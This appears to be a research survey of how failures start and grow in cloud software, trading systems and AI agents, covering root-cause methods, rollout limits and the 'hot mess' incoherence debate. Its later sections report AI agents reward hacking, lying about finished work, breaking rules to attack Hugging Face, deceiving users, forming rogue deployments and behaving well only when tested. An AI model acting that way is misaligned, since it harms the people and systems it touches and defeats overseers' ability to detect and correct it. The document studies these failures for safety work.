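*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests proposed fixes instead of using labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the system to the moment before the original action, then run the agent five times with the replacement and five times with the original, in case the agent would have recovered anyway. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. There were five failures that no model repaired.

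This measures whether a repair works, which is close to the counterfactual test and more objective than a label. But Canale and Soulis note that a repair can work without correcting the earliest cause. For example, someone could fix the research-paper run at step 33 without finding out what went wrong at step 3.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers cannot tell from a finished record whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want researchers to change the suspected cause, run the agent again, and check that the restored system behaves like the original.

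Their own experiment shows why that check is needed. They saved 24 states of a test system in which tools failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The final scores never changed, so a researcher who looked only at them would have missed the problem.

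When Anthropic reran its break-ins, it compared edited records with unedited ones. This makes the effect of each edit fairly credible, but it does not prove that the reruns matched the live incident in every respect.

### What the categories count

A count of failures by stage also depends on the available categories. One widely used scheme is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 failure modes and a collection of more than 1,600 runs, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). The modes, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues derived from 150 of those runs, fall into three groups: system design and specification, coordination between agents, and verification of the result.

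The first group is the largest, but it includes agents that disobeyed a clear task description, repeated steps they had already completed or lost track of the conversation. Most of these failures would count as planning faults here, so the group's size doesn't show that agents mostly fail because people give them bad goals. The verification group also needs careful interpretation, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that MAST's verification failures appear frequently in successful runs too.

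MAST has no label for some kinds of execution fault, such as a malformed tool call or an unreachable service. When the AgentRx researchers ran their tool on 1,022 MAST runs, it gave 7.6% of them a label with no counterpart in MAST.

AgentRx's nine categories convert more easily into run-time stages. The numbers in the table below come from the published percentages, but the assignment of categories to stages is an interpretation.

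| AgentRx runs | Total | Planning | Goal specification | Execution | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 23 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Cloud incidents | 42 | 28 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 31 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Mixed tasks from MAST and Who&When | 45 | 41 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

"Other" mainly covers requests that no available tool could carry out and actions that a website or safety policy blocked.

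Planning is the largest group in every row, but the figures for goal specification are less reliable. They come from a single category, "under-specified user intent", which also includes cases where the agent could have asked for the missing information and did not. A competent shop assistant would ask a customer which size to exchange, so many of those 21 failures could count as planning failures under the competent-reader rule.

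In the 220 runs Chen and colleagues studied, where failures seemed to start depended on whether they looked at which component failed or when. Components that interact with the outside world, such as those that browse the web or edit code, were responsible for roughly half or more of the failures, while planners and coordinators were responsible for 18% to 29%, which points towards execution. But in two of the three systems, the decisive steps clustered early in the run, and the researchers link these to initial planning and the assignment of work.

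An automated count might understate early faults. In Magentic-One, one of the two systems, the standard method found the exact step of the decisive error in 8% of runs where the error came in the first third of the run, compared with 52% where it came in the last third.

Researchers also exclude some kinds of failure before counting. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) leaves out runs that failed only because of infrastructure errors, on the grounds that the responsible step would be too easy to find. ReplayRCA leaves them out too. Excluding these runs makes sense in a test of diagnostic skill, but it removes many execution faults from the count.

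Faults in the task itself are easy to miss as well. Hu, Shukla and Huang point out in *Verifying the Verifiers* that a coding agent may fail a test because the instructions were ambiguous, the testing environment was broken or the grading was unreliable. Raj and colleagues checked how often a model noticed such problems in the 50 long failures they studied. On its first pass, Opus 4.8 identified only 5% of the cases where the benchmark was at fault, and after another prompt to keep searching, it identified half.

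None of these failed benchmark runs was a large accident. An agent that gives a wrong answer in a simulated shop harms nobody, and researchers can usually see its whole record. Large accidents also involve budgets, staff, customers and years of earlier decisions, which an agent's record leaves out. The experiments show that finding where a failure started is hard even under favourable conditions, but their percentages are weak evidence of how often AWS's engineers or the SEC's investigators are right.

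### Who writes the account

Many of the accounts used to classify the accidents came from parties with a stake in the findings. AWS, Google and Cloudflare investigated their own outages, and OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own models. They had the best access to the evidence and good reasons to find a fault that might recur, but they also had customers to reassure and lawsuits to avoid. It is easier for an operator to announce that it has fixed a defect than to admit that it cut too many staff or released a product too early.

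Operators sometimes accept blame. AWS admitted that an employee had entered a wrong input, and Anthropic revised its first diagnosis to attribute more of the fault to its own models. But an outsider could not easily have forced that revision. Even METR's investigators had to work within limits agreed with OpenAI.

In US aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to fight over how the reports are worded.

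Financial regulators often publish their findings as part of a settlement, as the SEC did with Knight. A settlement has to establish that a firm broke a rule, which may require much less than a complete history of the failure. It may also emphasise whatever the rule covers, so a regulator that enforces rules on controls will mostly report failures of control.

Records are often incomplete even when everyone cooperates. Chen and colleagues judged that no one could reliably diagnose at least 21% of the Who&When cases from the agents' outputs alone. When they withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the system, one method's accuracy at identifying the exact step where the failure started fell from 30% to 17%. Published accounts of agent accidents commonly quote what the agent wrote but leave out most of what it read.

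Too much material can also make it hard to find where a failure started. Raj and colleagues note that investigators of the Hugging Face attack recovered more than 70,000 messages and files, and that repeated readings turned up evidence they had missed. Raj and colleagues also warn that commercial models often hide their reasoning, so the original mistake may have happened in a step that nobody outside the company can see.

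Many failures never become public. A company has little reason to describe a fault it catches early, but it has to say something when it takes down thousands of websites. Published accidents therefore probably overrepresent faults that existing safeguards handle badly, just as operator errors were overrepresented among the failures that users of internet services noticed.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into factors in the system, such as its training data; in the context, such as a planted instruction; and in the agent's cognition, such as misunderstanding a request. According to the paper, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used to tell these causes apart. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to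 keep this material and provide it on request, because public reports usually leave out sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning or browser history.

These records would help with several of the doubtful classifications. The full prompt and system documentation would show what goal the agent received, and tool logs would show whether its commands worked as intended. The agent's reasoning might show whether it deleted Shumer's home folder because of a slip or a false belief. But that reasoning might not settle the matter, as Anthropic learned when it relied on what its own models had written. Investigators would still have to restore the session, change what the agent knew about the path and see whether it deleted the folder again.

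## What turns a small fault into a large failure?

The same small error can do enormous harm in one system and none in another. The difference usually depends on how fast the harm builds up and how long it continues before a person or an automatic limit stops it. The main exception is a system with the wrong goal, which can do great harm while working as designed.

To learn what turns a small fault into a large failure, it helps to compare large failures with similar faults that stayed small. Studying disasters alone can't establish the cause, because anyone who looks back at a disaster will find something that let it grow.

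### Rate, time and limits

In the simplest model, total harm equals the rate at which harm builds up multiplied by the time people take to detect and stop it. A hard limit caps the total if the system reaches the limit before anyone reacts.

The Knight Capital failure shows how much the limit can matter. By the SEC's figures, the firm built up about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales in 45 minutes, a total of $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second. If staff had stopped the software in half the time, Knight would still have held about $3.3 billion of unwanted positions. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit which, had it been enforced, would have stopped the trading in under a second at a steady pace.

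A real control would have been slower, and some orders already on their way to the exchanges would have gone through. But even with a ten-second delay, it would have kept the total to about $25 million, less than half a per cent of Knight's final total. Knight knew how to build such a control, because it already shut down some of one trading group's strategies automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

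The limit also has to measure what causes the harm. Knight's cap on order prices checked each order separately, but the harm came from sending millions of orders.

The table applies the model to Knight, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare's loss of customer addresses in February 2026. The estimate that CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The Cloudflare timeline comes from Tuber and Trumic's *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (2026).

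| Failure | Average rate | Time until stopped | Total by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $2.5 million a second | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion of positions |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 109,000 computers a minute | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 22 address blocks a minute | 50 minutes | 1,100 address blocks |

Cloudflare's clean-up job ran for 17 minutes before staff started to investigate, and they needed another 33 to find and stop it. At the same pace, the job would have removed all 4,306 customer address blocks in a little over three hours. Cloudflare plans to add an automatic stop for withdrawals that are too fast or too broad.

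The model leaves out what happens after somebody stops the fault. Cloudflare needed more than four hours to restore the last address blocks, and CrowdStrike's customers spent days repairing computers. The relevant time for outages therefore runs until the repair is complete.

The rate of loss may also change during a failure. Knight's own orders made up more than half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, so its later trades probably cost more than its earlier ones. PocketOS, by contrast, lost its whole database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to react, so faster monitoring would not have helped.

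### Failures that outlast their trigger

Sometimes removing the trigger doesn't end the failure. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes metastable failures, in which a temporary disturbance pushes a system into a bad state and the system then keeps itself there.

The usual mechanism is a retry. When a program gets no answer, it sends its request again, which works well if the problem was brief. In an example from a talk by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), on *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, retries keep a service overloaded:

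1. A service receives 700 requests a second and can handle 1,000.
2. Another program interferes with it, and its capacity drops to 600. Requests start to time out, so users' programs send them again.
3. The retries double the load to 1,400 requests a second.
4. The interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000. But 1,400 requests a second are still arriving, so they keep timing out and the retries continue.

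The load alone now keeps the service broken, so engineers have to add capacity or turn requests away. Huang and colleagues calculate the safe load by dividing normal capacity by the largest factor by which the load can grow. Here that is 1,000 divided by 2, or 500 requests a second. The operator would have to turn away at least 200 of the 700 original requests each second until the service recovered. If each program could retry twice, the load could triple and the safe load would fall to 333 requests a second. With no cap on retries, the load could grow without limit, so there would be no safe load.

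Normal capacity is about 43% above normal load, so the service will recover by itself if engineers remove the interference before retries raise the load by that much. A delay of a few minutes can therefore turn a brief slowdown into an outage that lasts for hours.

Companies often run above the safe level on purpose because staying below it is expensive. In this example, it would leave half of the service's capacity idle. A cache, which stores answers to common requests so that the database doesn't have to look them up again, creates a similar risk. If a database can handle 300 requests a second and a cache answers 90% of requests, together they can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

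Huang and colleagues described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, drawing on a search of hundreds of public incident reports and one case from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade fitted the pattern. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and operators ended more than half by shedding load. More than a third of the failures with a known duration lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. The collapse during recovery after AWS's 2025 DynamoDB outage looks like a more recent case.

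One of the failures stayed small. A database cluster running at only 10% to 30% of its capacity had a large spike in load and many retries, but it recovered as soon as the spike ended, and the incident lasted about ten minutes. This is the study's best evidence that spare capacity can determine how large a failure becomes, although it is only one case. The reports were also often vague, and Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement about which failures to include.

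These failures are hard to trace to a starting point. Huang and colleagues argue that their root cause is not a particular bug or broken part. In the Twitter case, engineers ran a routine load test on a busy day. Queues grew and filled the service's memory, so the software spent more time clearing memory, which slowed the work and made the queues longer. The test and the memory clearing both worked as intended. A failure like this may have no first fault, even though it has a trigger and an amplifier.

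Such failures are also hard to find in advance. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues explain in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that engineers must narrow down an enormous range of possible conditions before they can test for them.

### Minor errors that software mishandled

The strongest comparison between large and small failures comes from Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They randomly selected 198 serious failures that users reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost access or data.

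In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures. The original errors varied widely, from hardware faults to wrong settings.

Trivial mistakes caused 35% of the catastrophic failures. In one system, programmers had written a note to finish the error-handling code later, but never did. When a rare restart activated that code, a cluster of 4,000 machines went down. In another 23% of the failures, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the fault. The remaining cases were harder to detect. For example, one computer with faulty memory reported that almost every file it read was corrupt, and the storage system accepted these reports without checking them.

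The sample is limited because nearly half of its catastrophic failures (21) came from one database, HBase, and the bug reports it was drawn from miss many configuration mistakes. It also excludes errors that software handled well, because these never became failures. This exclusion makes 92% a poor estimate of how often bad error handling leads to disaster, but it doesn't explain why bad handling was so much rarer among the smaller failures.

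The bad handling may not always have been an amplifier. The unfinished code was there before the restart, and without that code users might have noticed nothing. In that case the unfinished code was the first fault and the restart was the trigger. The study therefore supports the slightly narrower conclusion that the harm from a minor error depends heavily on how the system responds to it.

Cloudflare says that in both of its large outages in late 2025, its code assumed that input would always be valid and had no safe way to continue when it wasn't. Where possible, its software now rejects unreadable settings and keeps using the last good ones.

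### One per cent of machines or all of them

A staged rollout limits how many machines a fault can reach before anyone notices it. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the first stage, a "canary", as a partial and temporary release that engineers evaluate before deciding whether to continue.

If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, the same fault would have taken down about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came soon after the update arrived, so the company would have had clear evidence of the fault before sending the update to more computers.

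CrowdStrike was already releasing its main software in stages, beginning with its own staff, but it sent out the smaller pattern updates much faster. Cloudflare also staged new programs but not new settings. Before its outage of June 2025, Google had released a new quota check in stages but not the policy data that then crashed it. In each case, the company treated data as safer than code, and the data activated a fault that the staged release had missed.

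CrowdStrike released its pattern updates quickly because they protect against new kinds of attack, and holding one back for a day leaves most customers without that protection.

Two of Cloudflare's failures allow a rough comparison between fast and gradual changes. According to InfoQ (2026), the outage of 5 December 2025 affected about 28% of the applications behind the company's network and followed a nearly instant worldwide change. The clean-up job of February 2026 worked through customers' address blocks gradually, so engineers could stop it with three-quarters of the blocks untouched. The faults were different, however, so the slower pace explains only part of the contrast. By May 2026 Cloudflare had begun releasing most settings in stages. It now expects a repeat of the November 2025 fault to reach only a small percentage of traffic.

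A canary release catches a fault only if the fault appears during the trial. A staged release of CrowdStrike's first patterns in March 2024 would not have revealed the fault, because none of them used the faulty field. Small trials can also miss overload. A database may keep working when 1% of machines restart and request their data, but fail when all of them do.

### When the system is good at pursuing the wrong goal

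Automatic limits and staged rollouts work only if harm can be told apart from normal operation, which is much harder when the goal itself is wrong.

According to the official account of the Flash Crash, the fund group's program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes. At the average price, that was about $1.9 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second, almost exactly Knight's pace. But Knight's orders came from a malfunction, whereas the fund group had planned to sell $4.1 billion of contracts. Any limit on size that allowed the planned sale would also have allowed the harmful one. The program could keep to 9% of trading volume with every order and still help push the market down.

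The program also amplified its own effect by following its instructions well, since it sold faster as the volume rose. If it had broken down halfway through, it would have sold fewer contracts into the falling market.

An AI agent's persistence and skill can also turn a small fault into a large failure. OpenAI's agents had learned in training that results mattered more than how they got them. A weaker agent facing an unsolvable task would probably have got stuck, but these agents found a way to cheat and went on to attack Hugging Face. Greater ability usually reduces harm from bad plans and clumsy execution, but here it let the agents pursue a bad goal much further. Unlike the fund group's program, they also broke explicit rules, so a network barrier they couldn't get around would have protected Hugging Face.

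A wrong goal can also delay detection, because the system may score well on its own measures. OpenAI's automatic graders rewarded cheating during training, so a small trial would have passed if engineers had judged it by the same grades.

Limits can still help when the harmful result is larger than any legitimate one, as it was with Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion basket.

### Are large accidents inevitable?

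After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have large accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, which Perrow calls interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly and there is little slack in which to intervene. Together, these properties let small faults combine and spread before operators understand what is happening. By "normal" Perrow means that the accidents follow from the system's design, not that they are frequent.

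Perrow also thought that organisations would struggle to manage both properties at once. They need people on the spot who can improvise when unexpected interactions occur, but they also need central control and rehearsed responses, because tight coupling leaves no time to discuss what to do.

Cloud services have plenty of both properties. Cloudflare's staff reached many of their tools through its own network, so an outage could lock out the people who needed to repair it. Perrow warned that safety measures can themselves add complexity, and the February 2026 outage is an example. Cloudflare had written the faulty clean-up job to replace a risky manual procedure, as part of the safety programme it began after the 2025 outages.

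The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply, where serious accidents seemed much rarer than his argument would suggest. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, for example, expertise matters more than rank when the flight deck is busy, and even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes. The researchers concluded that an organisation can combine central control with local judgement by switching between them.

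Neither side is easy to prove wrong. Perrow gives no date by which an accident must happen, so a long safe period doesn't refute his claim. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records. They didn't compare them with others that had similar habits and worse records, so they couldn't show that the habits were responsible. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found a long series of close calls. He judged that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better.

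Accidents in software may be inevitable, but it seems too strong to say that large ones are. Slack is hard to add to a nuclear reaction, but a software company can release changes gradually, cap retries or keep capacity in reserve. Each of these loosens the coupling, though it makes the work slower or more expensive. The database cluster that recovered in ten minutes had that kind of slack.

The habits of high-reliability organisations are harder to transfer, because they depend on people having time to act. In April 2026 Cloudflare held an emergency drill for more than 200 staff. Such a drill could well shorten an outage that lasts hours. But Knight would have passed the $2 million limit in a second, which is too fast for staff to react even if they had drilled for it.

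## Does the starting point move as automation becomes more capable?

Conventional cloud software mostly failed in execution, AI agents in ordinary use mostly failed in planning, and the break-ins by agents under test mostly started with a wrong goal. One explanation is that the starting point of failures shifts from execution towards the goal as systems get better at everything else. The cases support a shift from execution to planning fairly well. A further shift to the goal is plausible, but the evidence for it is still weak.

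### The argument for a shift

A fixed program can hardly fail in planning, because it has almost nothing to decide. An agent makes hundreds of decisions in one task, and any of them can be wrong. If agents learn to choose well and to carry out their choices reliably, the failures that remain will mainly start in the goals people give them.

The argument has three premises:

1. Systems that make few choices seldom fail in planning.
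2. More capable systems make fewer mistakes in planning and execution.
3. Mistakes in goals do not fall as fast.

As automation becomes more capable, the share of failures that start in the goal can rise even if nobody's goals get worse. Suppose an agent fails 30 times in 1,000 tasks, with 20 failures starting in planning, 8 in execution and 2 in the goal, so the goal accounts for 7% of failures. If a better model cuts planning failures to 2 and execution failures to 1 while goal failures stay at 2, the goal accounts for 40%, although total failures have fallen from 30 to 5.

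At first sight, the 23 classified cases fit the argument quite well.

| Cases | Goal specification | Planning | Execution | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and network outages | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Trading incidents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI agents in ordinary use | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| AI agents under test | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

But capability can't explain the difference between the last two rows, because some of the same models appear in both. In July 2026 alone, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of a home folder (execution), cleared a production database (planning) and took part in the attack on Hugging Face (goal specification). The work differed, though, because the testers, unlike ordinary users, had set tasks with no permitted solution or described the test wrongly.

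### Testing the premises

The first premise mostly holds. The power controller in Google's London data centre made the wrong decision even though it had very little to decide, but such failures were rare among the outages.

The second premise is true of any fixed task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks. But as agents improve, people give them longer tasks, which have more steps at which to fail.

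In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake. In software engineering, the step after a correct one was wrong 3.0% of the time. At that rate, a run of 28 steps, the average length, has a 57% chance of at least one mistake. An agent with a tenth of that error rate would have an 8% chance, but if users then gave it tasks ten times as long, the chance would return to 57%.

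Planning errors also remain common. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning. Recovery depended heavily on the environment. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks, because failing tests exposed errors they had overlooked, but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. The benchmarks fixed the goals in advance, so these results can't show how often a goal is at fault.

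The third premise is the most doubtful. A more capable model is better at working out what people left unsaid, so some vague instructions stop causing harm. But it can also find more ways to earn a faulty training reward without doing the work. The podcaster Wiblin quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model and 10% for the one before that. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns about advanced AI, describes agents that cheat on tests while citing the instruction not to.

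But developers can reduce this behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, its newer models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5. Goal faults probably don't disappear just because a model gets smarter, but these figures don't show that they will fall more slowly than planning faults.

### Bias, variance and a cold house

The opposing view is that capable agents will mostly fail because they are inconsistent, and only rarely because they steadily pursue a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

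error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the average result and the intended one. Variance measures how far individual results scatter around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

Take the family that wanted its house at 12 degrees, and suppose four different controllers each run the heating for four weeks.

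| Controller | Weekly temperatures | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 2, 22, 2, 22 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 8, 10, 8, 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| D | 11, 13, 11, 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Controllers A and B have the same total error, but A is consistently cold and B is erratic. D is never more than one degree off, yet it gets the same score as B because the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the error.

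Bias doesn't always come from a wrong goal, either. Controller A might have a setting of 2, but a misplaced sensor or a dead relay could produce equally consistent results. CrowdStrike's faulty update, an execution fault, crashed computers very consistently. So the split can't by itself show whether a failure started in the goal, the plan or the execution.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, coding, and questions about AI safety, and the models usually made at least 30 attempts at each. For coding, the researchers recorded which of a task's automatic tests each attempt passed.

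Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions across all the tasks and leading models they measured. Harder questions also take longer, so to control for difficulty they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This comparison is better evidence, but it doesn't establish the cause. A long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a property of the question.

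The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

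They also reused an earlier survey with 15 participants. Some ranked 60 machines, organisms, people and institutions by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent, but these rankings reflect people's impressions.

One remedy was to average many answers, which reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't do it with an irreversible action such as deleting a database.

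The paper also contains a version of the capability-shift argument. The researchers divide bias into two parts, how far the model deviates from its training objective and how far that objective deviates from what people wanted. If an objective is badly chosen, they expect the second part to dominate as better models reduce the other errors. They believe this part was negligible in their own tasks, so their experiments don't test the case in which the goal is wrong.

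### How much of the result is in the measure?

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest criticism of the size results. It shows that the version of the measure behind those results gives odd scores on multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the right answer 8 times out of 9 scores 1.000, the maximum incoherence, because the formula treats every error as variance when the most common answer is right. A model that picks the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scores 0.125.

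This can make a better model look less coherent. For example, a weak model that always gets five of ten questions wrong and answers the other five correctly 8 times out of 9 has an overall incoherence score of about 0.1. A stronger model that always gets six right and answers the other four correctly 8 times out of 9 scores about 1, even though it changes its answers less often.

Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families. These measures partly reflect accuracy, because a model that is always right never disagrees with itself. They show that larger models are more consistent overall, though the errors that remain could still vary from one attempt to the next. Even so, the results seriously weaken the claim that larger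 models behave more erratically.

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the researchers used "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense and then drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. It also distinguishes bias caused by lack of ability from bias caused by a wrong aim. One of the researchers replied, agreeing that the term was confusing and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The researchers had studied consistency between attempts, not whether the errors within one attempt went in the same direction.

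This limitation matters a great deal for accidents. Suppose a run scores 1 if the agent does harm and 0 if it doesn't. If harm occurs in a share *p* of runs, the error is *p*, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. The version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to reward-hack attacked in 38% of simulated runs, so its error-incoherence was 0.62. By this measure most of its error was incoherent, even though an attack takes a series of steps towards one goal. A disaster that happened once in a thousand runs would have an error-incoherence of 0.999, however purposeful the agent was in that run.

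The paper's senior author, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for a hasty blog post but defended the paper. Two of its three comparisons between intelligence and error-incoherence showed a clear positive relationship, and the link with task length was very robust. Sohl-Dickstein would also rather face a model whose errors are mostly variance, because an unintended goal would be less likely to persist across copies or over time. This is a fair argument about many copies acting together, but it is less reassuring if a single run can do the damage.

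Other studies of long tasks give the hot-mess view some support. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found, across 11 model families, that agents able to do a task sometimes drift gradually away from the sequence of tools that successful runs share. This reading assumes the differences between runs are random. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. About 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had no single turning point.

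The 2026 break-ins look different. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Claude Opus 4.7 went on to enter the real company's systems in most reruns. Random error is unlikely to produce such consistent behavior.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had listed 44 cases in which agents seem to have acted against their users' wishes on purpose. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). METR found both in 25 incidents. In 5 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

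METR's own tests supplied 18 of the incidents, which staff picked as the most interesting from a quick review of cheating cases. Public documents supplied 24, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies shared 2 anonymously. A company that publishes more will therefore appear more often. The catalogue also leaves out honest mistakes, such as the deletion of Grigorev's course platform, so it can't show whether deliberate overreach is more common than accidents. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that METR did not conclude that these agents have coherent long-term goals.

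*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, examined more than 183,000 conversations and command-line sessions that people had posted on the social network X. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

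So growing interest alone probably doesn't explain the rise. But the researchers counted all "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes agents openly acting against their users' intentions as well as scheming itself, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. Some of the 698 cases could therefore be planning faults like those in Replit's code freeze. Many of the posts were also screenshots, which are easier to fake than links to a conversation.

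Like the earlier catalogues of accidents, neither collection gives a rate per task, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. A 4.9-fold rise in incidents between October and March would mean that the rate had barely changed if people gave agents five times as many tasks, but that it had more than doubled if they gave them only twice as many. Dividing 698 by the number of posts doesn't help, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words connected with scheming.

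The public lists are probably also very incomplete. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

The UK's AI Security Institute can calculate a rate for its own test because it knows how many runs there were. But the test was one hard puzzle, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary office work.

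### Would a disaster look like an accident?

In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They contrast this industrial accident with an AI coherently pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to have. Both could be catastrophic, but an AI pursuing the wrong goal might also work around attempts to stop it.

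How an agent responds to obstacles is one of the better clues to where a failure started. When its first attempt doesn't work, a confused agent will often stop or fail in some new way, while an agent with a settled aim will look for another route to the same result, as OpenAI's agents did when they spent days trying to learn how a scorer worked.

If a plain warning about the danger stops the harmful action, the agent probably misunderstood its situation. Such warnings worked in many of the reconstructed accidents, but Mythos 5 barely changed its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

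Concealment before or during an action suggests that the agent acted deliberately, but concealment afterwards is harder to interpret because an agent that has learned to look successful may also hide an honest mistake.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit either picture neatly. The agents were persistent and skilled, but they were apparently trying to pass a test. A future disaster might be similar, with capable agents doing enormous damage for a trivial reward. Hägele and colleagues allow for this, since they say their results make research on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals relatively more important. On that practical point they agree with people who expect more failures to start in the goal as automation improves.

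Agents would also need the means to resist being stopped. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

An agent that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave is the hardest case to detect. Sohl-Dickstein counts this as bias because such an agent would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This fits the definition, but researchers can measure the bias only by sampling situations in which the agent would misbehave. If it recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, researchers will find no error, however many tests they run. A long record of small, muddled accidents is therefore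 weak evidence against a rare failure of this kind.

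## Where should oversight effort go?

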